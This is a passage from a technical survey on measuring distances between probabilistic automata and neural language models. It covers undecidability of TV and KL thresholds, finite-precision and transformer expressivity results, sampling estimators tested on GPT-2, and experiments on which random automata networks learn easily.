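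If the network instead makes b much rarer when the machine halts, the TV rises above 1/3, so whether the TV is greater than 1/3 is also undecidable. The L2 distance and both KL divergences move in the same directions as the TV, so their threshold questions are undecidable too. The maximum difference stays at 0.2, the difference between the two probabilities of the empty string, as long as the machine takes at least one step.

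### KL divergence

Treating all strings of n or more letters as a single outcome gives a lower bound on a KL divergence, because merging outcomes never increases the divergence. The bound approaches the true value as n increases. For KL(P||Q), it is 0.127 bits for n = 2, 0.165 for n = 5 and 0.1698 for n = 10, compared with a true value of 0.1699.

In general, however, there is no way to tell how close the result is. The long strings have little probability, but they can still add any amount to the divergence. A small change to the network in the equality proof gives the worst case. The changed network has an extra hidden unit d, which at each step becomes four times its previous value plus the value of the halting unit. It stays at 0 while the machine runs, and takes the values 1, 5, 21, 85 and so on after the machine halts. The score for another a is −d, and the score for the end symbol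 is 0.

If the machine never halts, the network equals P and KL(P||network) is 0. If it halts, the next-token divergence is about d/2 bits and roughly quadruples with each further letter, while the probability that P generates another letter only halves the weight of each term, so KL(P||network) is infinite. No algorithm can approximate this KL divergence, because doing so would decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The network is tight in both cases, because it always stops with probability at least 1/2. The TV distance is at most 2^−T, which may be far too small to detect.

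This cannot happen if the network gives every token at least a known probability δ after every prefix. Each next-token divergence in KL(PDFA||network) is then at most log₂(1/δ) bits, so prefixes of n or more tokens add at most log₂(1/δ) times their total prefix probability under the PDFA, which can be computed with the matrix formula. Summing the next-token divergences over all shorter prefixes, weighted by prefix probability, therefore approximates the divergence with an error no larger than this bound.

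For fixed-depth transformers and for recurrent networks with bounded units, one can in principle calculate a δ from the weights. Suppose the weights keep all scores between −10 and 10 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Then every token has a probability of at least e^−20/50,000, or about 4 · 10^−14, which limits next-token divergences to 45 bits. If the PDFA's strings reach a length of n tokens with probability 2^−n, as those of P do, prefixes of 14 or more tokens together add less than 0.01 bits.

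Approximating the reverse direction, KL(network||PDFA), requires a PDFA without zero probabilities and a bound on how often the network generates long strings. If one knows only that the network stops with probability at least 4 · 10^−14 at each step, the guarantee is nearly useless. Even with PDFA probabilities of at least one in a million, getting the error below 0.01 bits would require considering prefixes of up to almost 10^15 tokens.

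### Finite precision and fixed context

The undecidability proofs require hidden units of unlimited precision. The weights can be short numbers, but a unit that holds a stack needs two bits of precision for each bit on the stack. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough for a stack of about twelve bits.

With finite precision, a recurrent network has finitely many states. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) give the number as 2^(kD) for D hidden units of k bits each in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. Linear algebra can then decide whether the network's distribution equals a PDFA's, and the exact methods for the L2 distance and KL divergence also apply. But a network with 100 units of 32 bits, about the size of the largest that Weiss and colleagues used, has up to 2^3200 states, or about 10^963, and the equality test takes time proportional to the cube of the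 number of states.

A transformer with a fixed context window has one state for each possible window. With the Qwen vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, a window of ten tokens gives about 6 · 10^51 states, and a window of 1,000 tokens gives about 10^5181.

If the model also has to stop at a maximum length, it can generate only finitely many strings. One can then in principle calculate even the TV exactly, by adding up the differences in probability for all these strings and the PDFA's total probability for longer ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a method that can only query the model needs a number of queries proportional to the number of strings.

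Treating a real network as one fixed automaton requires fixing how its arithmetic is done. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, so their claims assume a fixed order. The two programs that Price and colleagues compared use the same weights but round differently, so they correspond to different automata.

### Transformers

A transformer without a fixed window can look back at the whole text, however long, so it is less obvious that finite precision makes it finite-state. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* proves that a small fragment of first-order logic, which defines only finite-state languages, can simulate every fixed-precision transformer language model. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adds that autoregressive models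 of fixed precision are deterministic, since they can generate each string in only one way. No such model can exactly equal the two-state PFA from the first section, which has no deterministic equivalent.

*Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) shows that transformers of a simplified type define exactly the distributions of counter-free PDFAs. These transformers have no position encodings, and each attention step picks out a single earlier position instead of averaging over many. A deterministic automaton is counter-free if, for some number k, reading any string k times in a row always leads to the same state as reading it k + 1 times.

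This sometimes rules out a distance of 0 without any calculation. Weiss and colleagues' three languages with unbounded histories all depend on cyclic counts, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. No counter-free automaton can track such a count forever, so the TV between these languages and any transformer of this type is above 0. It can still be arbitrarily small, because a large counter-free automaton can track the count for the first n steps, and longer strings are rare.

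The automaton for a transformer can be much larger than the one for a recurrent network of similar size. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that simplified transformers of this type, with size polynomial in N, can count up to 2^(2^N), which is about 10^308 for N = 10. The smallest equivalent automaton can therefore be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. They also show that testing whether two transformers accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, and that under standard assumptions no algorithm can do it in less than doubly exponential time.

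According to *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), no algorithm can decide whether a transformer with ordinary softmax attention and unlimited precision accepts at least one string, even if it has only two layers. The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. For any such equation, one can build a transformer that accepts a string exactly when its letter counts solve the equation.

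These theorems are about accepting strings, but one can extend them to probabilities. Suppose a language model runs such a transformer on every prefix. It gives all tokens and the end symbol the same probability, except that it raises the probability of stopping whenever the transformer accepts the prefix. The model equals the uniform one-state PDFA exactly if the transformer accepts nothing. Testing equality with a one-state PDFA is therefore undecidable for such models if precision is unlimited. (Standard language models let each position attend only to earlier ones, so the argument covers them only if the theorems also hold for transformers with this restriction.) The TV is still easy to approximate in principle, because the stopping probability never falls below that of a uniform choice.

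The answer also depends on what counts as the string. Many language models write a chain of thought, or intermediate tokens, before their final answer. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and other works study what this adds. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. The tokens record the computation, and the transformer determines what is on the tape at the current position by looking up the last time the machine was there.

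A finite-state model remains finite-state if we delete its chain of thought and compare only the answers. The simulation must therefore rely on something that a finite-state model lacks, such as position information that grows with the text. But even for a finite-state model, the deletion makes the comparison harder. Different chains of thought can lead to the same answer, so the answers follow a PFA instead of a PDFA. The exact formula for KL divergence then no longer applies in general, and by Kiefer's theorem no algorithm can decide in every case whether the TV distance exceeds a given threshold.

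The table covers a PDFA and a tight ReLU recurrent network of unlimited precision:

| | Is it 0? | Is it greater than a given positive number? | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum difference | undecidable | decidable, NP-hard | to any accuracy |
| TV | undecidable | undecidable | to any accuracy |
| L2 distance | undecidable | undecidable | to any accuracy |
| KL(PDFA\|\|network) | undecidable | undecidable | only from below, unless every token's probability has a known minimum |
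| KL(network\|\|PDFA) | undecidable | undecidable | only from below, unless the network's stopping probability has a known minimum |

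## Estimating distances by sampling

With most automata and neural language models, one can both draw random strings and compute the probability of any given string. Canonne and Rubinfeld call this combination dual access in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (2014). With dual access, about 18,450 strings are enough to estimate the total variation distance (TV) to within 0.01, regardless of alphabet size or string length.

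Samples alone are far less useful. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2020) reviews the known bounds. The number of samples needed to tell whether two unknown distributions over m strings are equal or at least a fixed distance apart grows as m^(2/3). The number needed to tell a small distance from a larger one grows as m/log m, which is almost as fast as m.

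Suppose one model chooses uniformly among all 2^20 strings of twenty letters a and b, and another chooses uniformly among a random half of them. Their TV is 1/2, but samples from both look like random strings until some string repeats, which takes about a thousand draws. For strings of ten tokens from the Qwen vocabulary, a repeat would take about 10^26 draws. With dual access, a single string from the first model proves that the two differ, because the second model gives it either probability 0 or twice the probability that the first does.

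Some services return text without probabilities. One can then fit a model to the samples and evaluate that model instead, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues do, but this works only for distributions with a simple structure. If each token depends directly on at most d others, the number of samples needed grows with the vocabulary size to the power d + 1, which is about 3.5 · 10^15 for the Qwen vocabulary and d = 2. Probabilities are also hard to obtain for models that write a chain of thought, because the probability of a final answer is a sum over all the chains of thought that lead to it.

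### Total variation distance

The TV is the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over the strings x to which P gives more probability than Q. Taking out the factor P(x) turns this sum into an average over strings drawn from P:

TV(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)).

To estimate the TV, one draws strings from P, computes max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) for each and takes the mean. For the one-letter models, this quantity is 1/3 for the empty string, 1/9 for a and 0 for anything longer. Its average under P is 1/2 · 1/3 + 1/4 · 1/9 = 7/36, which matches the known TV. Bhattacharyya and colleagues present this algorithm and credit Canonne and Rubinfeld with the case where the probabilities are exact.

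Every term lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the mean of N independent numbers in this range differs from its expected value by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For ε = 0.01, this bound falls to 5% at N = 18,445. The same bound requires 185 strings for ε = 0.1 and about 74,000 for ε = 0.005.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of strings needed in the worst case, and fewer are enough for most pairs of models. For P and Q, the terms have a standard deviation of 0.144, so about 800 strings from P estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If the strings are drawn from Q instead and the roles of the models are swapped, the standard deviation is 0.275 and the same accuracy takes about 2,900 strings. The two estimates should agree, so computing both is a useful check on the software.

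The estimate can still be accurate when the computed probabilities are slightly wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that relative errors of up to γ in both models' probabilities add at most 2γ/(1 − γ) to the error of the estimate, which is about 0.02 for γ = 1%. The estimator's terms also still lie between 0 and 1. *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems* (2025) uses a version of the estimator for models from physics whose probabilities can only be approximated.

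A mismatch between the program that generates the strings and the one that scores them can cause larger errors. If the scoring program computes probabilities from a slightly different distribution, at TV distance β from the true one, the bound grows by 3β. The effect can be large on long texts, as Price and colleagues found when they changed how the programs batched strings for scoring.

### Automata with negative values

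The estimator fails for a WFA that gives some strings negative values. One cannot draw strings from such a WFA, and although the estimator needs samples from only one model and could use the network's, two problems remain. If Q(x) is negative, the term 1 − Q(x)/P(x) is above 1 and has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. And if the automaton's values do not sum to 1, the positive and negative differences no longer cancel.

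The noisy copy of P from the first section shows both effects. For a string of odd length n, the term is 0.02 · 1.2^n, which is 1.3 for 23 letters and 218 for 51 letters. The estimates converge to 0.0094, but half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.0125. If the noise shrank as (−0.8)^n instead of (−0.6)^n, the terms would have infinite variance.

Adding (s − 1)/2 to the estimate fixes the second problem, where s is the sum of the automaton's values, which the matrix formula for prefix probabilities gives exactly. The result is half the sum of the absolute differences. In the example, s is 1.00625, so the corrected value is 0.0094 + 0.0031 = 0.0125. This correction does not remove the unbounded terms. Replacing the automaton's negative values with 0 removes these terms, but it also changes the automaton and its sum, so the estimate no longer describes the original model.

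### Very small distances

A fixed error of 0.01 is useless when the total variation distance is 2^−21, as it is between P and the 21-state automaton that copies P on strings of up to twenty letters. With 18,445 strings sampled from P, the estimate of this distance is exactly 0 about 99% of the time.

For some structured models, a better method guarantees a small relative error. *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues, 2026) gives one for mixtures of models that choose each token independently. The method goes through the positions one by one and keeps a weighted selection of prefixes. For each prefix, it stores the probability under every component of both mixtures. Whatever tokens follow, the final difference P(x) − Q(x) is a linear function of these probabilities. The method therefore selects prefixes so that the weighted sum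 of absolute values over them stays nearly the same for every linear function at once. The number of prefixes it must keep grows polynomially with the number of components, whereas the running time of Fu's method for mixtures of Markov chains grows exponentially.

The paper extends the method to non-negatively weighted automata that label the leaves of a fixed binary tree. One can represent a string of fixed length as such a tree, so the result should also apply when comparing two PFAs on strings of a single length. The method does not extend to neural networks, because a network's later probabilities are not linear functions of its hidden state.

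### KL divergence

The KL divergence averages log ratios, which have no upper limit, so its sampling estimate has no guarantee like the one for TV. Suppose strings with a total probability of 10^−5 under P have a log ratio of a million bits. They add 10 bits to KL(P||Q), but a sample of 10,000 strings contains none of them about 90% of the time. Each one it does contain adds 100 bits to the estimate. No sample size chosen in advance works for all models, because the strings can always be rarer and the ratio larger.

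Known bounds on the probabilities restore a guarantee, but one that requires too many samples to be practical. Suppose that generating a string takes at most 100 decisions and that both models give every token a probability of at least one in a million. The log ratio of a string then lies between −1,993 and 1,993 bits, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.9 billion strings to get within 0.1 bits. In practice, one has to judge the error from the spread of the sample, which does not reflect rare strings missing from it.

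The simplest estimator draws strings from P and averages log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). The estimate can be negative even though the divergence never is. For the one-letter models, this happens whenever the sampled strings average more than 1.41 letters, as they do in about 15% of samples of ten strings.

A second estimator uses the chain rule. It also draws strings from P, but it computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each prefix of a string and sums these divergences. Its expected value is the same, and the estimate is never negative.

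For P and Q, the log ratio of a string with n letters is 0.585 − 0.415n, and the sum of its next-token divergences is 0.085(n + 1). The number of letters has a standard deviation of √2, so the two estimators have standard deviations of 0.587 and 0.120 bits per string. The second estimator's variance is therefore 24 times smaller. Estimating the divergence to within 0.01 bits with 95% confidence takes about 13,200 strings with the first estimator and 555 with the second.

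The first estimate depends on which prefixes the sample visits and which token follows each one. The second averages over the next token exactly, so it varies only with the choice of prefixes, and sometimes not even with that. For the two memoryless models that generate exactly 1,000 tokens and choose a with probability 0.5 or 0.6, the second estimate equals the exact divergence of 29.4 bits for every string, while the log ratios of whole strings have a standard deviation of 9.2 bits.

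### Tests on GPT-2

Amini and colleagues call the second estimator Rao–Blackwellised, after the statistical technique of replacing a random quantity with its average given partial information. They tested it by taking a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews, fine-tuning it to write positive ones, and estimating the divergence from the fine-tuned model to the original. They used 512 prompts of two to eight tokens and generated 4,000 continuations of each.

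They also tested a correction from 2020 by John Schulman, which is common in software for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It adds α(Q(x)/P(x) − 1) to the natural logarithm of P(x)/Q(x). The added term has an expected value of 0 if P can generate every string that Q can, so it doesn't change what the estimator measures, and with α = 1 the result is never negative. The table gives the standard deviation for one string in the one-letter example, and the GPT-2 results with one continuation per prompt:

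| Estimator | One-letter models (bits) | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-string log ratios | 0.587 | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| Exact next-token divergences | 0.120 | 6.76 ± 0.11 |
| Schulman's correction, α = 1 | 1.108 | 6.28 ± 2.54 |
| Schulman's correction, best α | 0.415 | 6.76 ± 0.16 |

On GPT-2, using exact next-token divergences cuts the variance roughly in half, a much smaller reduction than in the one-letter example. With ten continuations per prompt, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 using whole strings and 0.03 using next-token divergences. These figures seem to be for averages over all 512 prompts. If so, the log ratio of a single continuation has a standard deviation of about 3.6.

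With α = 1, the correction made the estimate much worse. Amini and colleagues attribute the spread to negative reviews, which are unlikely under the fine-tuned model but were likely under the original, so their ratio Q(x)/P(x) is enormous. For some prompts, the variance of this ratio can be unbounded. For the one-letter models P and R, the ratio is (2/5)(8/5)^n, and its variance under P is also infinite. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability. The estimate would also be too low if the sample contained too few of the rare strings with huge ratios, because the added term is negative for most other strings.

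The second estimator adds little computation. A neural model already computes its whole next-token distribution to sample from it, and Amini and colleagues show that the running time stays of the same order. But the estimator requires both models' full next-token distributions, and some services return only the probability of the generated token.

### A case where the second estimator is worse

Amini and colleagues state as a theorem that the second estimator never has a larger variance than the first. This is true for each position separately but not always for the sum. Suppose the reference model generates aa and ba with probability 1/2 each, and the other model generates aa, ba and bb with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2:

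| Sampled string | Whole-string log ratio | Sum of next-token divergences |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 bit | 0.21 + 0 = 0.21 bits |
| ba | 1 bit | 0.21 + 1.58 = 1.79 bits |

The divergence is 1 bit, and the whole-string estimator gives exactly this value for every sample. The second estimator, which sums next-token divergences, is right only on average. The other model assigns too much probability to b as the first letter and then too little to a as the second. These errors cancel in the probability of ba, and so in its log ratio, but the second estimator counts both.

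Such exact cancellation is probably rare, and in the GPT-2 experiment the second estimator was clearly better. Both estimators can use the same strings, so one can compute both and keep the estimate with the smaller spread.

### Which strings to sample

The estimators of KL(P||Q) require strings from P. If only strings from another model D are available, one can weight each string by P(x)/D(x). Amini and colleagues use these weights in training, where the strings often come from a slightly older version of the model. The weights are safe if D generates long or unusual strings at least as often as P does. For example, the weights for P never exceed 2.5 when the strings come from R, but the weights for R have infinite variance when the strings come from P.

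Sampling is least efficient for rare strings, but one can often combine it with enumeration. For P and Q, one can add up the differences exactly for strings of up to four letters and sample only longer ones. Longer strings have a total probability of 1/32 under P, so any sampling error in their average is multiplied by 1/32 in the TV. By Hoeffding's inequality, an overall error of 0.01 then requires 19 sampled strings instead of 18,445. To draw a long string, one starts generation from the prefix aaaaa. With a larger alphabet, one would first draw a five-letter prefix with its prefix probability.

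Generation also has to stop somewhere, and how one treats the strings that reach the maximum length can change the result a great deal. Suppose one stops P and Q after two letters. A string that has reached aa then stands for all strings that begin with aa, so one has to use its prefix probabilities, 1/4 and 4/9. Three ways of treating it give:

| Strings that reach the limit | TV | KL(P\|\|Q) in bits |
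|---|---|---|
| Use prefix probabilities | 0.194 | 0.127 |
| Discard and rescale the rest | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| Treat aa as a finished string | 0.194 | 0.274 |
| True value without a limit | 0.194 | 0.170 |

Prefix probabilities give the previous section's lower bound on the KL divergence. They can also make the TV too small, but by at most the smaller of the two models' probabilities of reaching the limit.

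### Checking equivalence on samples

The extraction algorithm of Weiss and colleagues accepts an automaton if it finds no counterexample in up to 500 strings sampled from the network and the automaton. A counterexample is a prefix after which the network and the automaton give some next token probabilities that differ by more than the tolerance.

If a fraction p of all strings contains a counterexample, 500 independent strings contain none with probability (1 − p)^500. This is below 5% once p exceeds 0.6%. After a check without a counterexample, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.6% of strings contain one. (As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of strings.)

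This bound applies only to strings from the distribution that was sampled. If half of the 500 strings come from the network and half from the automaton, the bound is 1.2% for each model's own strings. It does not cover strings from a user or a corpus, which may contain prefixes that both models almost never generate. A prefix like a^20, where P and the 21-state automaton differ, appears in about one in a million strings from either model. Finding it with 95% probability would take over three million strings.

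Repeated checks weaken the bound, because each check is another chance for a wrong automaton to pass. On the Tomita grammars and the languages with unbounded histories, Weiss and colleagues needed at most two counterexamples, and so at most three checks, before accepting an automaton. Allowing for three checks raises the bound from 0.6% to about 0.8%.

In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) search for counterexamples instead of sampling them. They extract a WFA from a recurrent network that outputs one number for each string. During the search, they use regression to learn a function that maps the network's hidden state after a string to the WFA's vector of state weights after the same string. The search extends strings letter by letter, giving priority to those whose mapped vectors are far from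 every vector already examined. It stops extending strings from a neighbourhood once it has examined enough strings there.

In this method, a counterexample is a string for which the two outputs differ by at least 0.05. The search may never end, so Okudono and colleagues also declare the models equivalent if the most promising string is longer than twenty letters. A search that finds no counterexample gives no bound like the 0.6% above, because it does not draw strings at random.

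Okudono and colleagues compared the guided search with a breadth-first search, which tries short strings before long ones, but not with random sampling. On networks trained with uniformly random strings, the guided search had no clear advantage. Its mean squared error was 4.40 · 10^−4 in its better setting, compared with 4.21 · 10^−4 for a breadth-first search that took about as long. When the training strings excluded certain patterns, the guided search did best with a setting that stops searching a neighbourhood sooner. They suggest that a wider search finds counterexamples among the excluded strings, where the network's output is arbitrary and fitting the automaton to it does not help.

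For language models, the search would have to compare next-token distributions instead of string probabilities, because at most twenty strings can have a probability of 0.05 or more under any one model. Weiss and colleagues found that random sampling worked well enough in practice.

### Prefixes from the same string

Word error rate (WER) and NDCG are averages over prefixes, but the prefixes of one string are not independent samples. They share their first tokens, and an automaton that enters a wrong state may make wrong predictions for the rest of the string.

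Weiss and colleagues computed NDCG on 2,000 prefixes, including every prefix of each sampled string. Their third language with an unbounded history stops with probability 0.05 at each step, so generating a string takes 20 steps on average, and the 2,000 prefixes come from about 100 strings.

Suppose an automaton for this language mispredicted every token in one string in ten, so that its WER was 0.1. If 2,000 prefixes were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.007. When the prefixes come from about 100 strings of varying length, the standard error is about 0.042, six times as large. Resampling whole strings instead of prefixes, and recalculating the score each time, gives a realistic estimate of the standard error.

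Averaging the WERs of single strings is not a correct way to avoid the problem, because it gives the prefixes of short strings more weight. Suppose that strings come from P and that an automaton gets only the first prediction for each string wrong. On average, one in two predictions is wrong, so the WER is 0.5. The average of the single-string WERs is higher, at 0.69, because half of the strings are empty and have a WER of 1.

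## Neural networks trained on strings from a known automaton

To test what neural networks can learn, researchers generate a random PDFA, sample strings from it, train a network on those strings, and estimate KL(automaton||network). Repeating this with hundreds of automata shows which properties of an automaton make its distribution hard to learn.

### Subtracting the entropy

KL(automaton||network) is the network's cross-entropy on the automaton's strings minus the automaton's entropy. For a PDFA, the entropy has an exact formula,

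entropy = α(I − M)⁻¹ξ,

where ξ lists the entropy of the next-token distribution in each state. The row vector α(I − M)⁻¹ contains the expected number of visits to each state. The one-letter model P visits its only state twice per string on average, and each decision has an entropy of 1 bit, so its entropy is 2 bits.

The cross-entropy has no such formula for a neural network, so one has to estimate it from sampled strings. Suppose a network trained on P has learned Q instead. The negative log probability of a string of n letters under Q is 1.585 + 0.585n bits, and the estimated divergence is 0.585 times the average length of the sampled strings, minus 0.415. The estimate equals the true value of 0.170 bits if the average length is one letter, but it is negative if the average is less than 0.71. About 31% of samples of ten strings give a negative estimate, compared with 15% when the average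 log ratio is used instead.

Using the exact entropy can therefore make the estimate worse. If the network is a perfect copy of P, the log ratio is 0 for every string, so a single sample gives the right answer. Subtracting the exact entropy instead gives an estimate equal to the average length minus 1, which has a standard deviation of 0.032 bits for 2,000 strings and is negative about half of the time.

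Longer strings add more noise. If an automaton's strings average 46 symbols at 2 bits per symbol and the stopping probability is constant, a cross-entropy estimate from 2,000 strings has a standard error of about 2 bits per string. Dividing the cross-entropy by the number of decisions in the sample, and the entropy by the expected number, removes most of this noise, and all of it for the perfect copy of P.

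### Which random automata are hard to learn

In 2024, Borenstein and colleagues applied this design to 2,100 random PDFAs in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*. Each automaton had 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols. Every state had a transition for every symbol, leading to a randomly chosen state.

They also controlled the rank of each automaton. They computed the next-token distributions by applying a softmax to a matrix of random scores, with one column per state. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. They reduced the rank of the same matrix step by step to produce up to eight automata that shared their transitions but differed in how varied their predictions were.

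The rank matters because a softmax network also computes its scores as a linear function of its last hidden vector. Borenstein and colleagues state as a theorem that the vector needs at least as many dimensions as the automaton's rank. (This can be one too many. With a one-letter alphabet, only the difference between the two scores affects the prediction, so one dimension is always enough, even if the rank is 2.)

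They sampled 20,000 strings from each automaton and trained about 15,000 LSTMs and 15,000 transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, giving the last hidden vector between 2 and 16 dimensions. They then fitted a linear regression for each architecture. The table shows how many bits the predicted divergence per string changes when a property increases by one standard deviation and the others stay the same:

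| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence when all properties are average | 8.72 | 13.5 |
| Rank | +4.10 | +2.99 |
| Average string length | +3.21 | +11.70 |
| Entropy of the automaton | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Number of states | +0.68 | +0.60 |
| Number of symbols | +0.22 (not significant) | +2.10 |
| Size of the hidden vector | −0.63 | −2.76 |

Rank was the strongest predictor for LSTMs, and string length was the strongest for transformers. Part of the length effect follows from the chain rule, because a network that makes the same error at every decision has a divergence proportional to the expected number of decisions. The chain rule does not explain why the length effect is more than three times as large for transformers as for LSTMs.

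Automata with more entropy are easier to learn, which seems odd. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that a very random automaton has little structure to learn. The coefficient for entropy is hard to interpret without the one for length, because longer strings usually have more entropy. If entropy and length both increase by one standard deviation, the predicted divergence rises by 3.8 bits for transformers and 2.3 bits for LSTMs.

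The absolute divergence values are less reliable than the comparison between architectures. The researchers split the strings so that none appeared in both the training set and the test set, which tends to remove frequent strings from the test set. For example, suppose an automaton generates one particular string half of the time and otherwise picks one of 2^20 other strings at random. Its entropy is 11 bits. If the frequent string goes into the training set, every test string has a negative log probability of 21 bits, so even a perfect network appears to have a divergence of 21 − 11 = 10 bits. The researchers also cut strings off at 256 symbols. This lowers the estimate, but probably only slightly, because they had excluded automata whose strings averaged more than 46 symbols.

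The LSTMs did better than the transformers on the same test strings, but this advantage may depend on how the networks were trained. Each network was trained for only two passes over the data, with the same settings for every automaton, and Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge that transformers are particularly sensitive to these settings. They expect the LSTMs would outperform the transformers even with better tuning, but did not test this.

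### Local predictability

*Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, by Someya and colleagues, examines whether networks learn a distribution more easily if the last few symbols are enough to predict the next one. Their measure, the m-local entropy, is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given only the m − 1 symbols before it. In a long string that repeats aabb, for example, each symbol is followed by a or b equally often, so the 2-local entropy is 1 bit. The last two symbols always determine the next one, so the 3-local entropy is 0.

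One can calculate this measure exactly for an automaton. The researchers combined three state counts with three alphabet sizes and generated 25 PDFAs for each of the nine combinations, using five random structures with five sets of weights each. They trained LSTMs and transformers on 20,000 strings from each PDFA and estimated the divergence per symbol on another 5,000. Their networks were larger than the 2024 networks, with 512 hidden units in the LSTM and 768-dimensional vectors in the transformer, and they trained until the validation loss stopped improving.

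The table shows the correlation between 3-local entropy and divergence, with the LSTM first and the transformer second:

| | 32 symbols | 48 symbols | 64 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 states | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.73 | 0.23 / 0.57 |
| 24 states | 0.29 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.74 | 0.12 / 0.86 |
| 32 states | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.82 |

All of these correlations are positive, as are those for contexts of other lengths. Most of the transformer's correlations are strong. The evidence for the LSTM is weaker because five of its nine correlations are 0.40 or lower. With 25 unrelated pairs of numbers, a correlation stronger than 0.40 in either direction occurs about 5% of the time. The LSTM again had a lower divergence than the transformer in every configuration.

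Someya and colleagues ran a companion experiment on about 200,000 sentences of English news. Nobody knows the entropy of English, so they could not calculate a KL divergence. Instead, they rearranged the words of every sentence by reversible rules, such as reversing the sentence or applying a fixed shuffle within windows of three to seven words. A reversible rule does not change the entropy, so the difference in cross-entropy between two versions equals the difference in KL divergence.

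The experiment used 124 versions of the text. For both architectures, a linear fit on 4-local entropy explained about 92% of the variation in cross-entropy. This is only a correlation, and the shuffling also makes the text harder in other ways. For example, one of the rules uses a different permutation for each sentence length, and a network reading from left to right cannot determine the length until the sentence ends.

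### Errors in rarely visited states

A single divergence for the whole automaton can hide a serious local error. Take a PDFA that starts in state 1 and moves to state 2 if it emits a c:

| | a | b | c | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| State 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose a network copies state 1 exactly, but after a c it assigns probability 0.49 to a, 0.01 to b and 0.5 to stopping. It has not learned the main feature of state 2, that b replaces a. Its next-token divergence in that state is 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.01) = 2.82 bits.

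But only one string in 500 contains a c, so the automaton visits state 2 an average of 0.004 times per string. The total divergence is 0.004 · 2.82, or about 0.011 bits. A network that copies state 2 exactly but stops in state 1 with probability 0.544 instead of 0.5 has the same total divergence. A cross-entropy estimated on 2,000 strings has a standard error of about 0.03 bits, so subtracting the entropy from it would not detect either error.

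Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, deal with this by splitting the divergence into parts. In a PDFA, every prefix leads to exactly one state, so one can group the terms of the chain rule by state. Let v(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, which is the sum of the prefix probabilities π(u) over the prefixes u that lead there. Then

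KL(automaton||network) = Σ v(s) · D(s),

D(s) = Σ (π(u)/v(s)) · KL(automaton(·|s) || network(·|u)),

where the second sum runs over the prefixes that lead to s. D(s) is the network's average error per visit to the state. In the example, it is 0 for state 1 and 2.82 bits for state 2. (One of the paper's formulas for this split omits the division by v(s). Without it, the parts do not add up to the total.)

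The next-token divergence is a sum over symbols, so it can be split further by transition. Let p(x|s) be the automaton's probability for symbol x in state s. The automaton uses the transition for x from s an average of v(s)p(x|s) times per string, and the transition's contribution is this number times the average of log₂(p(x|s)/network(x|u)). Summing the contributions of all transitions with the same symbol gives the split by symbol. In the example, all of the error comes from the b in state 2. The contribution of a single transition or symbol can be negative, even though D(s) is never negative.

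### Intervening on the training data

These local scores can be used to study how often a symbol or state must occur in the training data before a network learns it. One method is to generate many automata, sample a corpus from each, and compare how often the symbol occurs with how well the network predicts it. This comparison can be confounded, because automata that rarely generate the symbol may differ from the others in ways that also affect learning.

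Snæbjarnarson and colleagues illustrate this with an automaton that generates either strings made up only of a's or strings containing an odd number of b's. Tracking whether a count is odd or even is the parity problem, which theory suggests is hard for transformers. Changing the automaton's weights to make the parity strings rarer also changes the average string length. If a network then does badly on parity strings, it may have been trained on too few of them, or it may have trouble with parity regardless of the number of training examples.

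They solve this by leaving the automaton unchanged and sampling strings from it under the condition that the whole corpus contains a given symbol, state or transition exactly N times. Sampling corpora without this condition and discarding those with the wrong count is impractical for rare events. In the two-state example, a corpus of 500 strings contains about one c on average, and only about one corpus in 10^66 contains exactly fifty.

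Instead, they replace each weight in the automaton with a list of weights, one for each possible number of occurrences. If one counts the letters in strings from P, the weight for the letter becomes (0, 1/2, 0, …) and the weight for stopping becomes (1/2, 0, 0, …). Multiplying two lists adds the counts, so the probability of a path with two letters, 1/8, goes in the place for two. Summing over all paths gives the probability of each count.

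To sample the strings, the program first decides how many occurrences each string will have. It then generates each string symbol by symbol, adjusting the probabilities so that the string reaches that number. For two strings from P with three letters in total, the four ways to divide the letters between them are equally likely, because each has probability 1/32.

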